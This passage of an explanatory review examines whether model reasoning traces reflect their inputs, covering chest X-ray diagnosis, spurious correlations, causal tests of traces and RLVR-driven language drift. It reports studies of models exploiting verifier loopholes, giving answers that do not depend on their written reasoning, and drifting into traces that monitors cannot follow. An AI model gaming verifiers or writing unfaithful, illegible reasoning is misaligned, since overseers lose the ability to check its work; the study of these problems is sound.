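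The 2026 paper also maps the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. The model divides the X-ray into 256 visual tokens. With "lung opacity", it gave high attention to relevant areas of the lung as it wrote the location of the finding. With "opacity", that attention shrank to a few isolated spikes. When the model got to pneumonia, it no longer attended to the critical regions.

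This example illustrates how a trace might stop reflecting the image. Yang and colleagues call it representative, but a single case cannot show how often such reversals happen. The wording's contribution is also hard to judge. In the invented example, two runs with the same word disagreed 32% of the time, so a fair test would continue each version many times and compare the rates of each diagnosis. The attention maps are also inconclusive, because different text will usually produce different attention. Only an experiment that altered the attention directly could show that its loss changed the diagnosis.

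The two terms may also be less alike than they seem. "Lung Opacity" is one of the 14 labels in MIMIC-CXR, alongside pneumonia, atelectasis and cardiomegaly. A model tuned on that dataset could have learned to associate the full phrase with particular diagnoses, so dropping "lung" would remove information. Such sensitivity to wording would still be a weakness, since a doctor looking at the same image would not change three diagnoses over one word. But a learned association is a different problem from random instability and might need a different remedy.

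### When reasoning leaves the video behind

Luo and colleagues offer broader evidence that reasoning can make a model's answers less faithful to its visual input. They asked models questions about videos, requesting either an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on eight of ten benchmarks. Its accuracy on VideoHallucer, which tests for invented details, fell from 51.8% to 44.1%. Reasoning hurt most on quick perceptual questions, such as whether the scene had changed, but helped with tasks like counting movements.

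They call the problem "visual thinking drift". Many of the faulty traces were logically sound but started from something that was not in the video, or from an early moment that later events had superseded. They propose that each token depends on both the text so far and the video, and that as the trace grows, the model attends more to its own words and the video has less influence. The scores fit this explanation but do not prove it on their own. Taking a majority vote over 20 reasoned answers improved accuracy considerably, which suggests that part of the problem is random variation between traces.

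The harm seems smaller for stronger models. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored higher with reasoning than without it on seven of the ten benchmarks, and its score on spatial questions rose from 27.8% to 45.3%.

Luo and colleagues propose a Visual Evidence Reward as a remedy. A larger model first lists the details in each training video that are needed to answer the question. During reinforcement learning, a language model checks whether each trace refers to those details. A response that does so and gives the correct answer earns a bonus of 0.3. The smaller model is therefore rewarded for agreeing with the larger model's account of the video, which may contain mistakes.

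The resulting model, Video-VER, scored 4 points higher on average than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 9 points higher on VideoHallucer, when both reasoned step by step. The average advantage shrank to less than 2 points when the original model answered immediately, so most of the improvement came from undoing the harm that reasoning had caused.

Comparing Video-VER with Video-R1 gives a better idea of what the reward contributed. Video-R1 is an earlier reasoning model from the project that supplied much of Video-VER's training data. The two models score within about a point of each other on seven of the benchmarks, but Video-VER is ahead by 8.9 points on VideoHallucer and 18.6 on EventHallusion, which both test for invented content. It makes sense that a reward for citing evidence would help most on those two.

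### Familiar steps in a new combination

Reasoning can also fail because a problem differs from those in the training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied this with small models trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The tasks applied two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN. The model had to write the intermediate string as its reasoning and the last string as its answer.

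When the training data included the same combination of operations, the models got the reasoning and the answer entirely right 100% of the time. When it included both operations but not the combination, this fell to 0.01%. When the test included an operation that was not in the training data, it fell to 0%.

The reasoning could also be right when the answer was wrong, and vice versa. In one test of new combinations, the models wrote the correct reasoning every time but almost never the correct answer. In another, they had learned to apply the operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order. Their reasoning was wrong every time, but their answers were always correct because both orders give the same result. (APPLE becomes CCYRN whether the first letter is moved to the end before or after the letters are replaced.) Catching both kinds of error would have required checking both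 the reasoning and the answers.

Zhao and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they changed the length or format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make the reasoning match the length used in training. Inserting, deleting or replacing a token in the question also lowered accuracy, especially when the change affected the letters or the operations. These are all examples of covariate shift, because the new problems follow the same rules as the old ones.

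They support their account with a theorem. If $\Delta$ measures the difference between the training and test distributions from 0 to 1, and the loss on each problem lies between 0 and $B$, the expected test loss is at most the sum of the training loss, $2B\Delta$ and a term that shrinks with more data. This puts an upper limit on the expected test loss but does not show that the loss will be high. When $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the limit is at least 1, which no model's loss can exceed under any distribution shift.

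The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, although the failures they produced are probably more extreme than anything a deployed model would show, because a model trained on two operations is unlikely to learn a general method for combining them. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends after fine-tuning two ordinary language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of puzzle, but they acknowledge that failures in natural language may be subtler. Performance on a previously unseen combination also recovered quickly after fine-tuning on data in which only about 0.015% of the examples used that combination.

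### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A change in the reasoning trace can alter the answer only if the model uses the trace. Researchers test whether it does by removing, replacing or damaging the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports how models' answers changed when their reasoning was removed or replaced with incorrect reasoning. When an ellipsis replaced the reasoning, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the models mostly did not need the text. Incorrect reasoning changed more answers. On a task about spotting anachronisms, where reasoning had contributed least to accuracy, it changed over half of every model's answers. A model that answers well without reasoning can therefore still be misled by bad reasoning.

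Written reasoning also had a strong effect in other experiments. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), giving a model the reasoning from a different question cut its accuracy on a general knowledge test to around 20–40%, where guessing would score 25%. The same swap barely affected a model trained to reason in internal vectors instead of words. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a subtler test. Experimenters inserted hints into the traces of three open reasoning models and checked whether expected elements disappeared from the responses. As the title indicates, the traces influenced the outputs.

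The effect of a small change depends on where in the reasoning trace it occurs. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the "commitment boundary", because the model's answer usually stays the same afterwards. On average, this boundary came after 13–23% of the trace for gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. Cutting off the later text made little difference to the answer, even though much of that text looked like careful checking.

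They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed 20% after it. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model had to answer immediately after the altered early text and could not detect the errors first, as von Recum and colleagues' models often did. The later text also affects the answer, since changing half of its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

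If chest X-ray models behave the same way, replacing "lung opacity" with "opacity" would be most dangerous early in the trace, before the model has settled on a diagnosis. Late in the trace, the same replacement might make the written explanation worse without changing the diagnosis.

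## How do spurious correlations enter the reasoning during tuning?

The chest X-ray model may have learned to link "lung opacity" with certain diagnoses. This link is useful if it comes from the diseases themselves, but it is a spurious correlation if it holds only in the tuning records. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) attributes spurious correlations either to coincidence or to a confounder, a hidden cause of two things that makes them vary together. Training does not filter out these correlations, because the data only show which things occurred together. Testing whether one thing depends on another requires changing one and seeing whether the other changes.

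### One finding at two hospitals

In an invented example, a hospital tunes a model on its own chest X-rays. The hospital treats many infections, and 80% of its patients with a pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) also have pneumonia. The model learns to write "pleural effusion" in its reasoning trace and then infer pneumonia from that phrase. At a second hospital that adopts the model, most effusions come from heart failure, and only 30% of patients with one also have pneumonia.

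For every 100 patients with an effusion, the model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in 20 at the first hospital and in 70 at the second. In all of these cases the effusion is on the X-ray, so a reviewer who only compared the findings in the trace with the image would approve every trace.

More training at the first hospital would not help, even if the X-rays contained evidence that was equally reliable at both hospitals. Suppose signs in the lung tissue give the right answer for 75% of patients with an effusion at each hospital, whether or not they have pneumonia. At the first hospital, an effusion puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1. Clear lung tissue divides those odds by 3, to 4 to 3, so pneumonia is still the better guess. The most accurate policy at that hospital is therefore to answer "pneumonia" for every effusion and ignore the lung tissue. At the second hospital, the odds start at 3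 to 7, so the better guess depends on the lung tissue. A model that used the lung tissue would be right for 75% of these patients, compared with 30% for a model that always answered "pneumonia".

Among patients with an effusion, this is label shift, because only the share with pneumonia differs. The model fails so badly because its tuning did not require it to learn the signs of pneumonia.

### What the records contribute

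Real records offer many chances to learn such a rule. In MIMIC-CXR, Yang and colleagues found that 40.87% of patients have two or more diseases and 19.97% have three or more. A model should learn some of these combinations. Pneumonia, for example, often causes consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Other combinations are misleading because they depend on who happens to come to the hospital, and the counts do not separate the two kinds.

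After supervised fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues' model was 54.9% accurate for consolidation and 70.0% for pneumonia, two conditions that often occur together, but 95.9% accurate for pneumothorax (air around a lung). They see this gap as a sign of spurious correlations. But consolidation may simply be harder to recognise, and accuracy for pleural effusion was 71.7%, hardly better than for pneumonia.

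Chance correlations are more likely for rare conditions because the training data contain fewer examples of them. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant details, such as a cable or a slight tilt, each appear in half of all X-rays. If the training data contain only ten X-rays of a certain fracture, about 11 of those details will appear in at least nine of the ten by chance. With 1,000 X-rays of the fracture, practically none of the details would appear in 90% or more.

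Models also learn how common each finding is. *HalluCXR* (2026), which counted the errors of six vision-language models on chest X-rays, reports that they missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. They most often invented lung opacity, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly, which are all common. One would expect these errors if the models relied on how common findings are, but some rare findings are also hard to see, and the prompt may have encouraged the models to speculate.

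Uncertain labels can create a correlation that exists only in the labels. Radiologists often write that an opacity "may represent pneumonia". If the developers count every such sentence as a case of pneumonia, the model learns that opacity means pneumonia, even if half of those patients turn out to be healthy. If they discard the uncertain cases, the model trains only on clear ones. Yang and colleagues found many uncertain cases for every disease in MIMIC-CXR. They list uncertain cases and the rarity of some diseases as sources of drift, but their main experiments do not separate the two.

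Cues from a particular hospital or scanner are harder to spot, because they may have nothing to do with the patient. The closest real counterpart to the two-hospital example is an experiment by Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*. They tuned MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on MIMIC-CXR, first with 2,000 reasoning traces written by a larger model and then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 X-rays. They tested it on X-rays from two other places, Stanford Hospital (the CheXpert dataset) and the NIH Clinical Center. Their main score was macro-F1, the average F1 over all conditions, which ranges from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning raised it from 0.282 to 0.346 on CheXpert but lowered it from 0.299 to 0.243 on the NIH images.

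Berger and colleagues suspect that the gain came from the model adapting to a labelling convention, because CheXpert shares its 14 labels with MIMIC-CXR, while the NIH labels come from another method that does not mark uncertainty. A cue specific to the training hospital cannot explain the gain, because CheXpert also comes from a different hospital.

Their detailed scores suggest an even more modest reading. Nearly two-thirds of the gain on CheXpert came from one label, Lung Opacity, which the NIH test leaves out. On the nine conditions that both tests include, the CheXpert average rose only from 0.264 to 0.274. Before any tuning, MedGemma had scored 0.362 on CheXpert and 0.243 on the NIH images. Reinforcement learning returned the model almost exactly to those scores, so it may have undone the effects of supervised fine-tuning instead of adding a new shortcut. Each test had only about 500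 X-rays.

Reports also contain stock phrases, such as "unchanged" or "new from prior exam", which radiologists write when they have an earlier scan to compare. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes models that learned these phrases from reports without seeing the earlier scans, and then wrote them for patients who had never had one. In a reasoning trace, a false "unchanged" could make a new problem look like an old one. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) warns that a model can also learn which question wordings almost always have the answer "yes", or which diagnoses go with a patient's age or sex. The size of the problem seems to vary between models. In *HalluCXR*, "template overfitting" made up about 3% of the errors in the five models checked for it, and two-thirds of those cases came from one model, LLaVA-NeXT.

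### When only the answer earns a reward

Reinforcement learning can strengthen any of these habits. One of the rewards that Berger and colleagues tried measures the overlap between the correct labels $Y$ and the model's labels $\hat{Y}$:

$$J(Y,\hat{Y}) = \frac{|Y \cap \hat{Y}|}{|Y \cup \hat{Y}|}$$

One example is a patient at the invented first hospital who has an effusion and perhaps pneumonia, but nothing else. If the model lists only the effusion, it earns 1 when the patient has no pneumonia and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.6. If it adds pneumonia without looking further, it averages 0.9. At the second hospital, listing only the effusion would average 0.85, and adding pneumonia would average 0.65. The reward is therefore a good guide at each hospital, but a model trained at the first learns a habit that lowers its reward at the second.

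The reward also requires a reasoning block in the right format and penalises short responses. Apart from these checks, two traces that end in the same labels receive the same reward, even if one examines the lung tissue and the other goes straight from effusion to pneumonia.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a trace as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes while a hint or a loophole in the checker is present but fails once the experimenters remove it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that the training signal itself can cause models to exploit such loopholes. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies rewards that are random, deliberately wrong or given only for the right format, and argues that they can switch a model from working problems out to recalling memorised answers. During training with these rewards, models that had already seen the test questions became more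 confident in the answers but worse at predicting the text of the questions.

Checking the reasoning helps only if the check is strict enough. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a model for marking regions of the X-ray and for describing what was in them. When the reward did not tie each region to its own finding, the model tended to write identical findings for different regions.

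Some studies find that reinforcement learning makes reasoning worse, but *Correlation or Causation* (2025) concludes that RLVR gradually strengthens the causal links in a model's reasoning and weakens spurious ones. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a causal link.

### A causal graph of the trace and the answer

Yang and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. $X$ is the input (the image and the prompt), $T$ is the reasoning trace, $Z$ is the answer and $D$ is the "latent concept drift" during tuning. In this graph, $X$ and $D$ affect $T$, and all three affect $Z$.

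In this graph, the trace $T$ is a mediator because some of the input's effect on the answer passes through it. $D$ is a confounder because it affects both the trace and the answer, so it can make them vary together even when the model does not use its trace.

For example, suppose a hospital pools equal numbers of outputs from two versions of a model without recording which version ($D$) wrote each one. Version A mentions an effusion in 80% of its traces and diagnoses pneumonia in 90% of patients. Version B mentions an effusion in 20% and diagnoses pneumonia in 10%. The mention doesn't influence the diagnosis in either version. Yet in the pooled outputs, 74% of the traces that mention an effusion end in a pneumonia diagnosis, compared with 26% of those that don't.

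The remedy is to intervene. The expression $P(Z \mid T=t)$ describes the answers that follow when the model happens to write trace $t$. With the do-operation, $P(Z \mid \mathrm{do}(T=t))$ describes the answers that follow when an experimenter puts trace $t$ in place, whatever the model would have written. Yang and colleagues use this to define an effect of the trace on the answer:

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[Z_{t,d} - Z_{t',d}\right]$$

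If $Z$ is 1 for a diagnosis of pneumonia and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the change in the rate of pneumonia diagnoses when the experimenter replaces trace $t'$ with trace $t$ and holds $D$ at $d$. In the pooled example, $\psi$ is 0 for either version, although the raw difference was 48 percentage points.

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the back-door path, the route by which the confounder misleads, as $X \leftarrow D \rightarrow Z$, but its graph has no arrow from $D$ to $X$. The 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues gives the path as $T \leftarrow D \rightarrow Z$, which matches the arrows. Both papers also describe $D$ as affecting the answer "through the pathway" $D \rightarrow T \rightarrow Z$. The argument also needs the direct arrow from $D$ to $Z$, because without it $D$'s whole influence would pass through the trace and $D$ would not be a confounder.

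A more serious difficulty is that Yang and colleagues never observe $D$. They report accuracy and the quality of the generated text, but do not estimate $\psi$. What $D$ could be inside a single model is also unclear. With fixed weights and a given image and prompt, the model samples the trace at random and computes the probabilities of its answers from the input and the trace alone, so no hidden variable is left to affect both the trace and the answer. $D$ makes more sense as something that differs between models or between stages of tuning, like the version in the pooled example.

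On that reading, anyone who can edit a model's traces can estimate its $\psi$ by running each trace many times and comparing the answers. Von Recum and colleagues did much the same when they inserted errors into traces. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) proposes a related measure, the average causal effect of one reasoning step on another.

However, $\psi$ can be large even when the reasoning is unsound. In the two-hospital example, replacing "pleural effusion" with "no effusion" in the trace would change the diagnosis, so $\psi$ would be large. The model does use its trace, but it follows a bad rule. The rule comes from a confounder, the first hospital's mix of patients, which lies outside the model and is not represented separately in the graph.

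The graph still helps distinguish two faults. A trace may have no influence on the answer, or it may influence the answer through a link that holds only in the training data. Editing the trace while keeping the weights and the image unchanged can expose the first fault. Finding the second requires changing the image or testing the model at another hospital.

### Changing the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for the first fault. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. Before and after training, they cut each trace off after every token $k$ and recorded $p_k$, the probability of the model's eventual answer if it had to respond at that point. Their score for causal importance is the average distance between these early probabilities and the final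 one, $p_n$:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_n)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The score is 0 if the answer is as likely at every cut as after the full trace.

The causal importance of the written reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. Where it ended low, a model trained to answer immediately became about as accurate as one that reasoned first, so the written reasoning had contributed little. In one matrix-manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to vague plans without the intermediate steps.

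Causal importance rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. This may help explain why *Correlation or Causation* reached a more favourable conclusion. Perhaps training strengthens the link between trace and answer when a task cannot be solved without written reasoning, and lets it weaken otherwise. When a model has a low causal importance score, reading the trace will not reveal how it got its answer. A low score does not prove a spurious correlation, however, because a model may solve an easy puzzle correctly before it writes anything.

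### Changing the image

Swapping the image tests whether a model uses it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR. One model answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Four others did use the image, but when the researchers replaced an X-ray with one that called for the opposite answer, these models kept about half of the answers they had previously got right. A medical model given only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also received the images.

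*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on medical images, using 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Training raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, a difference of only nine questions. When the experimenters swapped each image for a random one from the same benchmark, the original model changed 48.2% of its answers and the trained model changed 39.8%. The share of responses that described something in the image but kept the same answer after the swap was 38% before training and 43% after.

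An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the image, because a question such as "Is the liver normal?" may have the same correct answer for both images. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the trained model ignored the image in the other 60.2% of its answers. On VQA-RAD, a benchmark of radiology questions, the trained model changed only 29% of its answers after the swap, but its accuracy fell from 63% to 46%. The original model changed 43%, and its accuracy fell less, from 54% to 45%. The trained model's changes, though fewer, may have more often reflected relevant differences between the images.

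Stronger evidence of a shortcut comes from PMC-VQA, the collection that supplied the training questions. When the images were replaced with a plain grey square, training raised accuracy on PMC-VQA from 29% to 48% but did not raise it on the other three benchmarks. The model seems to have learned something specific to how PMC-VQA words its questions and answers. A model trained only on text did better with the wrong pathology images (65%) than with the right ones (56%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

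Some gains without images are more benign. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems, rewarding correct answers. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank image or with a diagram from another problem. They then tested the models on four visual maths benchmarks with the correct images, which gave these average scores:

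| Images during training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.72% | 50.89% |
| Correct images | 44.74% | 53.52% |
| Blank images | 42.25% | 53.15% |
| Images from other problems | 42.45% | 54.23% |

When trained without the right diagrams, the smaller model kept about half of its improvement, and the larger model kept nearly all of its improvement or slightly exceeded it. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that cannot see the diagram invents its contents, but in some traces it still reasons correctly from the text and reaches the right answer. The reward reinforces those traces. Before training, the 7B model already solved 9.7% of the geometry problems with blank images, so there were some correct answers to reinforce.

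Zhang and colleagues' own tests with blank images do not support their inference that this kind of training makes models rely more on text. Removing the images at test time lowered the untrained 7B model's score by 21.69 points and the normally trained model's by 22.84, so the trained model depended on the images at least as much. Training helped most where the question contained most of the information. On MathVerse, one of the benchmarks, the normally trained 7B model gained 4.95 points on the questions with the most text and 1.65 on those with the least. The simplest explanation is that the model improved at geometry but hardly at reading diagrams.

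Improvement at geometry carries over to new problems, so a gain that does not depend on the image is not necessarily a spurious correlation. The risk may be greater with chest X-rays. The text of a geometry problem often contains enough information to reason from, but the question "Does this patient have pneumonia?" contains almost none about the patient. If a model earns rewards on that question without using the X-ray, it has little to learn except which answer is usually right at the training hospital.

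## Why does reinforcement learning change the language of the reasoning?

A reward based only on the final answer does not depend on whether the model used the X-ray or how it words its reasoning. After reinforcement learning, some models switch languages partway through a trace, use ordinary words in odd senses, or write passages that people cannot follow. Sullivan and Koller, who call such changes language drift, reproduce part of a trace by OpenAI's GPT-5 in which one line reads, in full, "Ear illusions." Developers read traces to check what a model is doing, and this gets harder as the traces move away from ordinary language.

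### What the reward leaves free

Suppose a model can solve a maths problem in either plain English or a private code, and is right 90% of the time with both. Under RLVR, its expected reward is 0.9 however often it uses the code. SFT on plain-English examples discourages the code, because the penalty $-\ln \pi(z,y \mid x)$ depends on the trace as well as the answer. The choice of language would add $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the penalty if the model wrote plain English half the time, and 4.6 if it did so 1% of the time.

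This explains why RLVR allows the wording to change, but not why the wording does change. Part of the reason may be the way the training algorithm assigns credit. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to the same question. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

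If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. An odd phrase in a correct response therefore gets the same credit as the steps that solved the problem. These effects should mostly cancel out over many questions, but a phrase could become more common if it helps the model, or if it appears in correct responses by chance early in training.

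### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as the expected KL divergence from human language to the model:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^{HL}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^{HL}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

$P^{HL}$ is the distribution of prompts, traces and answers in human language, and the divergence covers the trace and the answer together. Nobody can compute $P^{HL}$, so the theorems treat it as fixed but unknown.

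They describe training as a sequence of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. They assume that from one checkpoint to the next, the expected reward $R(\pi)$ never falls in RLVR and the average penalty on the examples never rises in SFT. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has at least a tiny probability in human language, in the examples and in the models.

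Their first result is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. Over all the RLVR sequences that could follow from a given starting model,

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{RL}) = \infty$$

The proof uses a policy that always answers a prompt with the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. It mixes this policy with the starting model. Increasing the policy's share never lowers the reward, but it drives the probability of every other trace towards zero. Those traces include everything people normally write, so the divergence grows without limit.

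SFT, by contrast, has a ceiling. For any starting model and set of examples, there is a finite number $C$ such that

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{SFT}) \leq C$$

The average SFT penalty equals a constant plus the divergence from the examples to the model. Since the penalty never rises, the model never ends up further from the examples than it started. The examples are a fixed distance from human language. KL divergences cannot be added like ordinary distances, so the proof also uses the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the examples. This ratio is finite because no text has zero probability in the examples.

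The last theorem concerns the price of limiting drift. Let $B(\epsilon)$ be the set of models whose drift is at most $\epsilon$. For every $\epsilon \geq 0$ there is a larger limit $\delta$ such that

$$\max_{\pi \in B(\delta)} R(\pi) > \max_{\pi \in B(\epsilon)} R(\pi)$$

A policy that always gives the answer most likely to be correct earns the highest possible reward. Its drift is infinite because it never gives the other answers that people sometimes give, so the best model within any finite drift limit must earn less. Mixing a little of the ideal policy into that model raises its reward. The mixture must exceed the drift limit, because the model was already the best one within it.

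### What the theorems leave open

The proof of unlimited drift constructs the drifted model directly instead of reaching it by gradient descent, the small weight adjustments used in real training. It therefore doesn't show that training would ever produce such a model. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RLVR makes drift possible but doesn't itself cause it. They cite "RL's Razor", a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the starting model. Sullivan and Koller's setting also leaves out the KL penalty that many developers use.

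The upper bound for SFT may be too high to matter in practice, since $C$ can be very large. The bound also keeps the model close to its examples rather than to good English, so SFT on examples written in a private code would teach the model that code.

The theorem about limits is true even for a model whose traces never change. Suppose people answer an easy sum correctly 99% of the time, whichever trace they write, and a model copies the human traces exactly but answers correctly 99.9% of the time. Its drift is $0.99\ln(0.99/0.999) + 0.01\ln(0.01/0.001)$, or about 0.014. If it made only one error in a million answers, its drift would be about 0.08. The drift becomes infinite when the model makes no errors, but a limit of 0.08 would reduce this model's reward by only about a millionth.

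Sullivan and Koller reply that a change in the answers alone still counts as language drift. If a model wrote typical human traces for a problem that people usually get wrong, but then gave correct answers, it would no longer be using the words in their usual sense. That is a fair point about such a model, but a model could also improve by writing more of the rare traces in which people reason correctly.

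By this measure, a model that reasons in ordinary English can drift further than one that writes gibberish half the time. Suppose people solve a hard problem 5% of the time. A model solves it 95% of the time, but its successes read just like people's successes and its failures just like their failures. Its drift is $0.05\ln(0.05/0.95) + 0.95\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.65. Another model writes exactly as people do in half of its responses and produces gibberish in the other half. Its drift is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

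The theorem therefore does not support Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that developers cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. It shows that limiting drift, as they measure it, involves some trade-off. They say they have not established how steep that trade-off is, and none of their experiments tests it.

### Three small models and one dataset

The experiments instead compare how much models drift under SFT and RLVR. Sullivan and Koller used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with written solutions, and three small base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They trained each model five times with each method, for a total of 30 runs. The RLVR runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

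Sullivan and Koller could not measure distance from human language, so they measured how easily other models could follow the traces. They cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and gave each piece, without the maths question, to three other small models. These readers had to guess the first model's eventual answer. The design came partly from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). In a second version, the readers were the other four runs of the same model, trained with the same method.

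The table gives the accuracy of each model and the area between its RLVR and SFT legibility curves. A negative number means readers found the RLVR traces harder to follow.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Legibility to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
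| Legibility to sibling runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

RLVR made the traces of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than SFT did, even for models that had gone through the same training. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run develops its own way of writing. If so, developers could not assume that a model trained on the same tasks would make a good monitor. GRPO might cause these differences by rewarding phrases that happen to appear in high-scoring traces, since those phrases would vary between runs, but the experiments do not test this.

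The drift in these small models was mild. In one problem, a customer gets a 30% discount on dog grooming that normally costs $100. A Llama model trained with RLVR wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", although the problem gives no price for the dog, and then correctly answered that the customer pays $70. In another trace, it had to work out 2 fewer than 25 and wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The subtraction is backwards but the result is right, as if the model had come to use the minus sign in its own way.

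Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that language drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, and that Qwen did not drift because it had little to discover. Before training, Qwen often solved a problem and then kept writing new problems until it ran out of space. Its first answer was correct 41% of the time, and its last answer, the only one that RLVR rewarded, was correct another 20% of the time. About two-thirds of its improvement could therefore come from learning to stop. By the same count, Llama scored 8% and Gemma 3% before training, so most of their later success was new.

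This is suggestive, but the experiment compares three models on one dataset, so it doesn't compare familiar tasks with novel ones. Qwen is larger than the other two models and learned from different data. A better test would be to train one model on both tasks it could already solve and tasks it could not. The near-zero result for Qwen means only that its traces were about equally legible after RLVR and SFT, and both methods may have changed them.

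Legibility is also an imperfect measure of drift. Llama and Gemma still got most problems wrong after RLVR, and a reader may fail to predict the outcome of a muddled solution even when it is written in ordinary English. The comparison at similar accuracy only reduces this problem, because two models that are wrong equally often can make different kinds of mistakes.

### When the reasoning mixes languages

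Language mixing has also appeared in much larger models. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The model's accuracy on AIME, a competition maths exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but some of its reasoning traces mixed English and Chinese. Training included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could keep moving away from the base model.

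For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for language consistency:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

To measure any loss in performance, it trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Language consistency in the traces declined steadily without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward did about as well in maths but slightly worse in coding. Sullivan and Koller cite this loss as consistent with their theorem about limits, but it is small and occurred in only one of the two subjects. The reward also does not guarantee clear reasoning, since "The total cost of the dog is $100" would earn the full reward because every word is English.

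Other estimates of how much language consistency reduces performance vary. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) notes that Magistral, another reasoning model, lost little performance when its developers made its language more consistent. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a consistency reward restored it without reducing accuracy.

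Models can also stop reasoning in the user's language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as GRPO training went on, reasoning reverted to the dominant language of the model's original training text, and performance fell severely in languages that were rare in that text. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) tested rewards for reasoning in the language of the prompt. The rewards had the intended effect, but after training in many languages, models that reasoned in English were still 6.6 percentage points more accurate.

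Much of this gap probably comes from making a model reason in a language it knows less well, so it is a poor guide to how much a model loses when its English trace is kept readable. Anyone who reads English can also still read a trace that has switched entirely to English.

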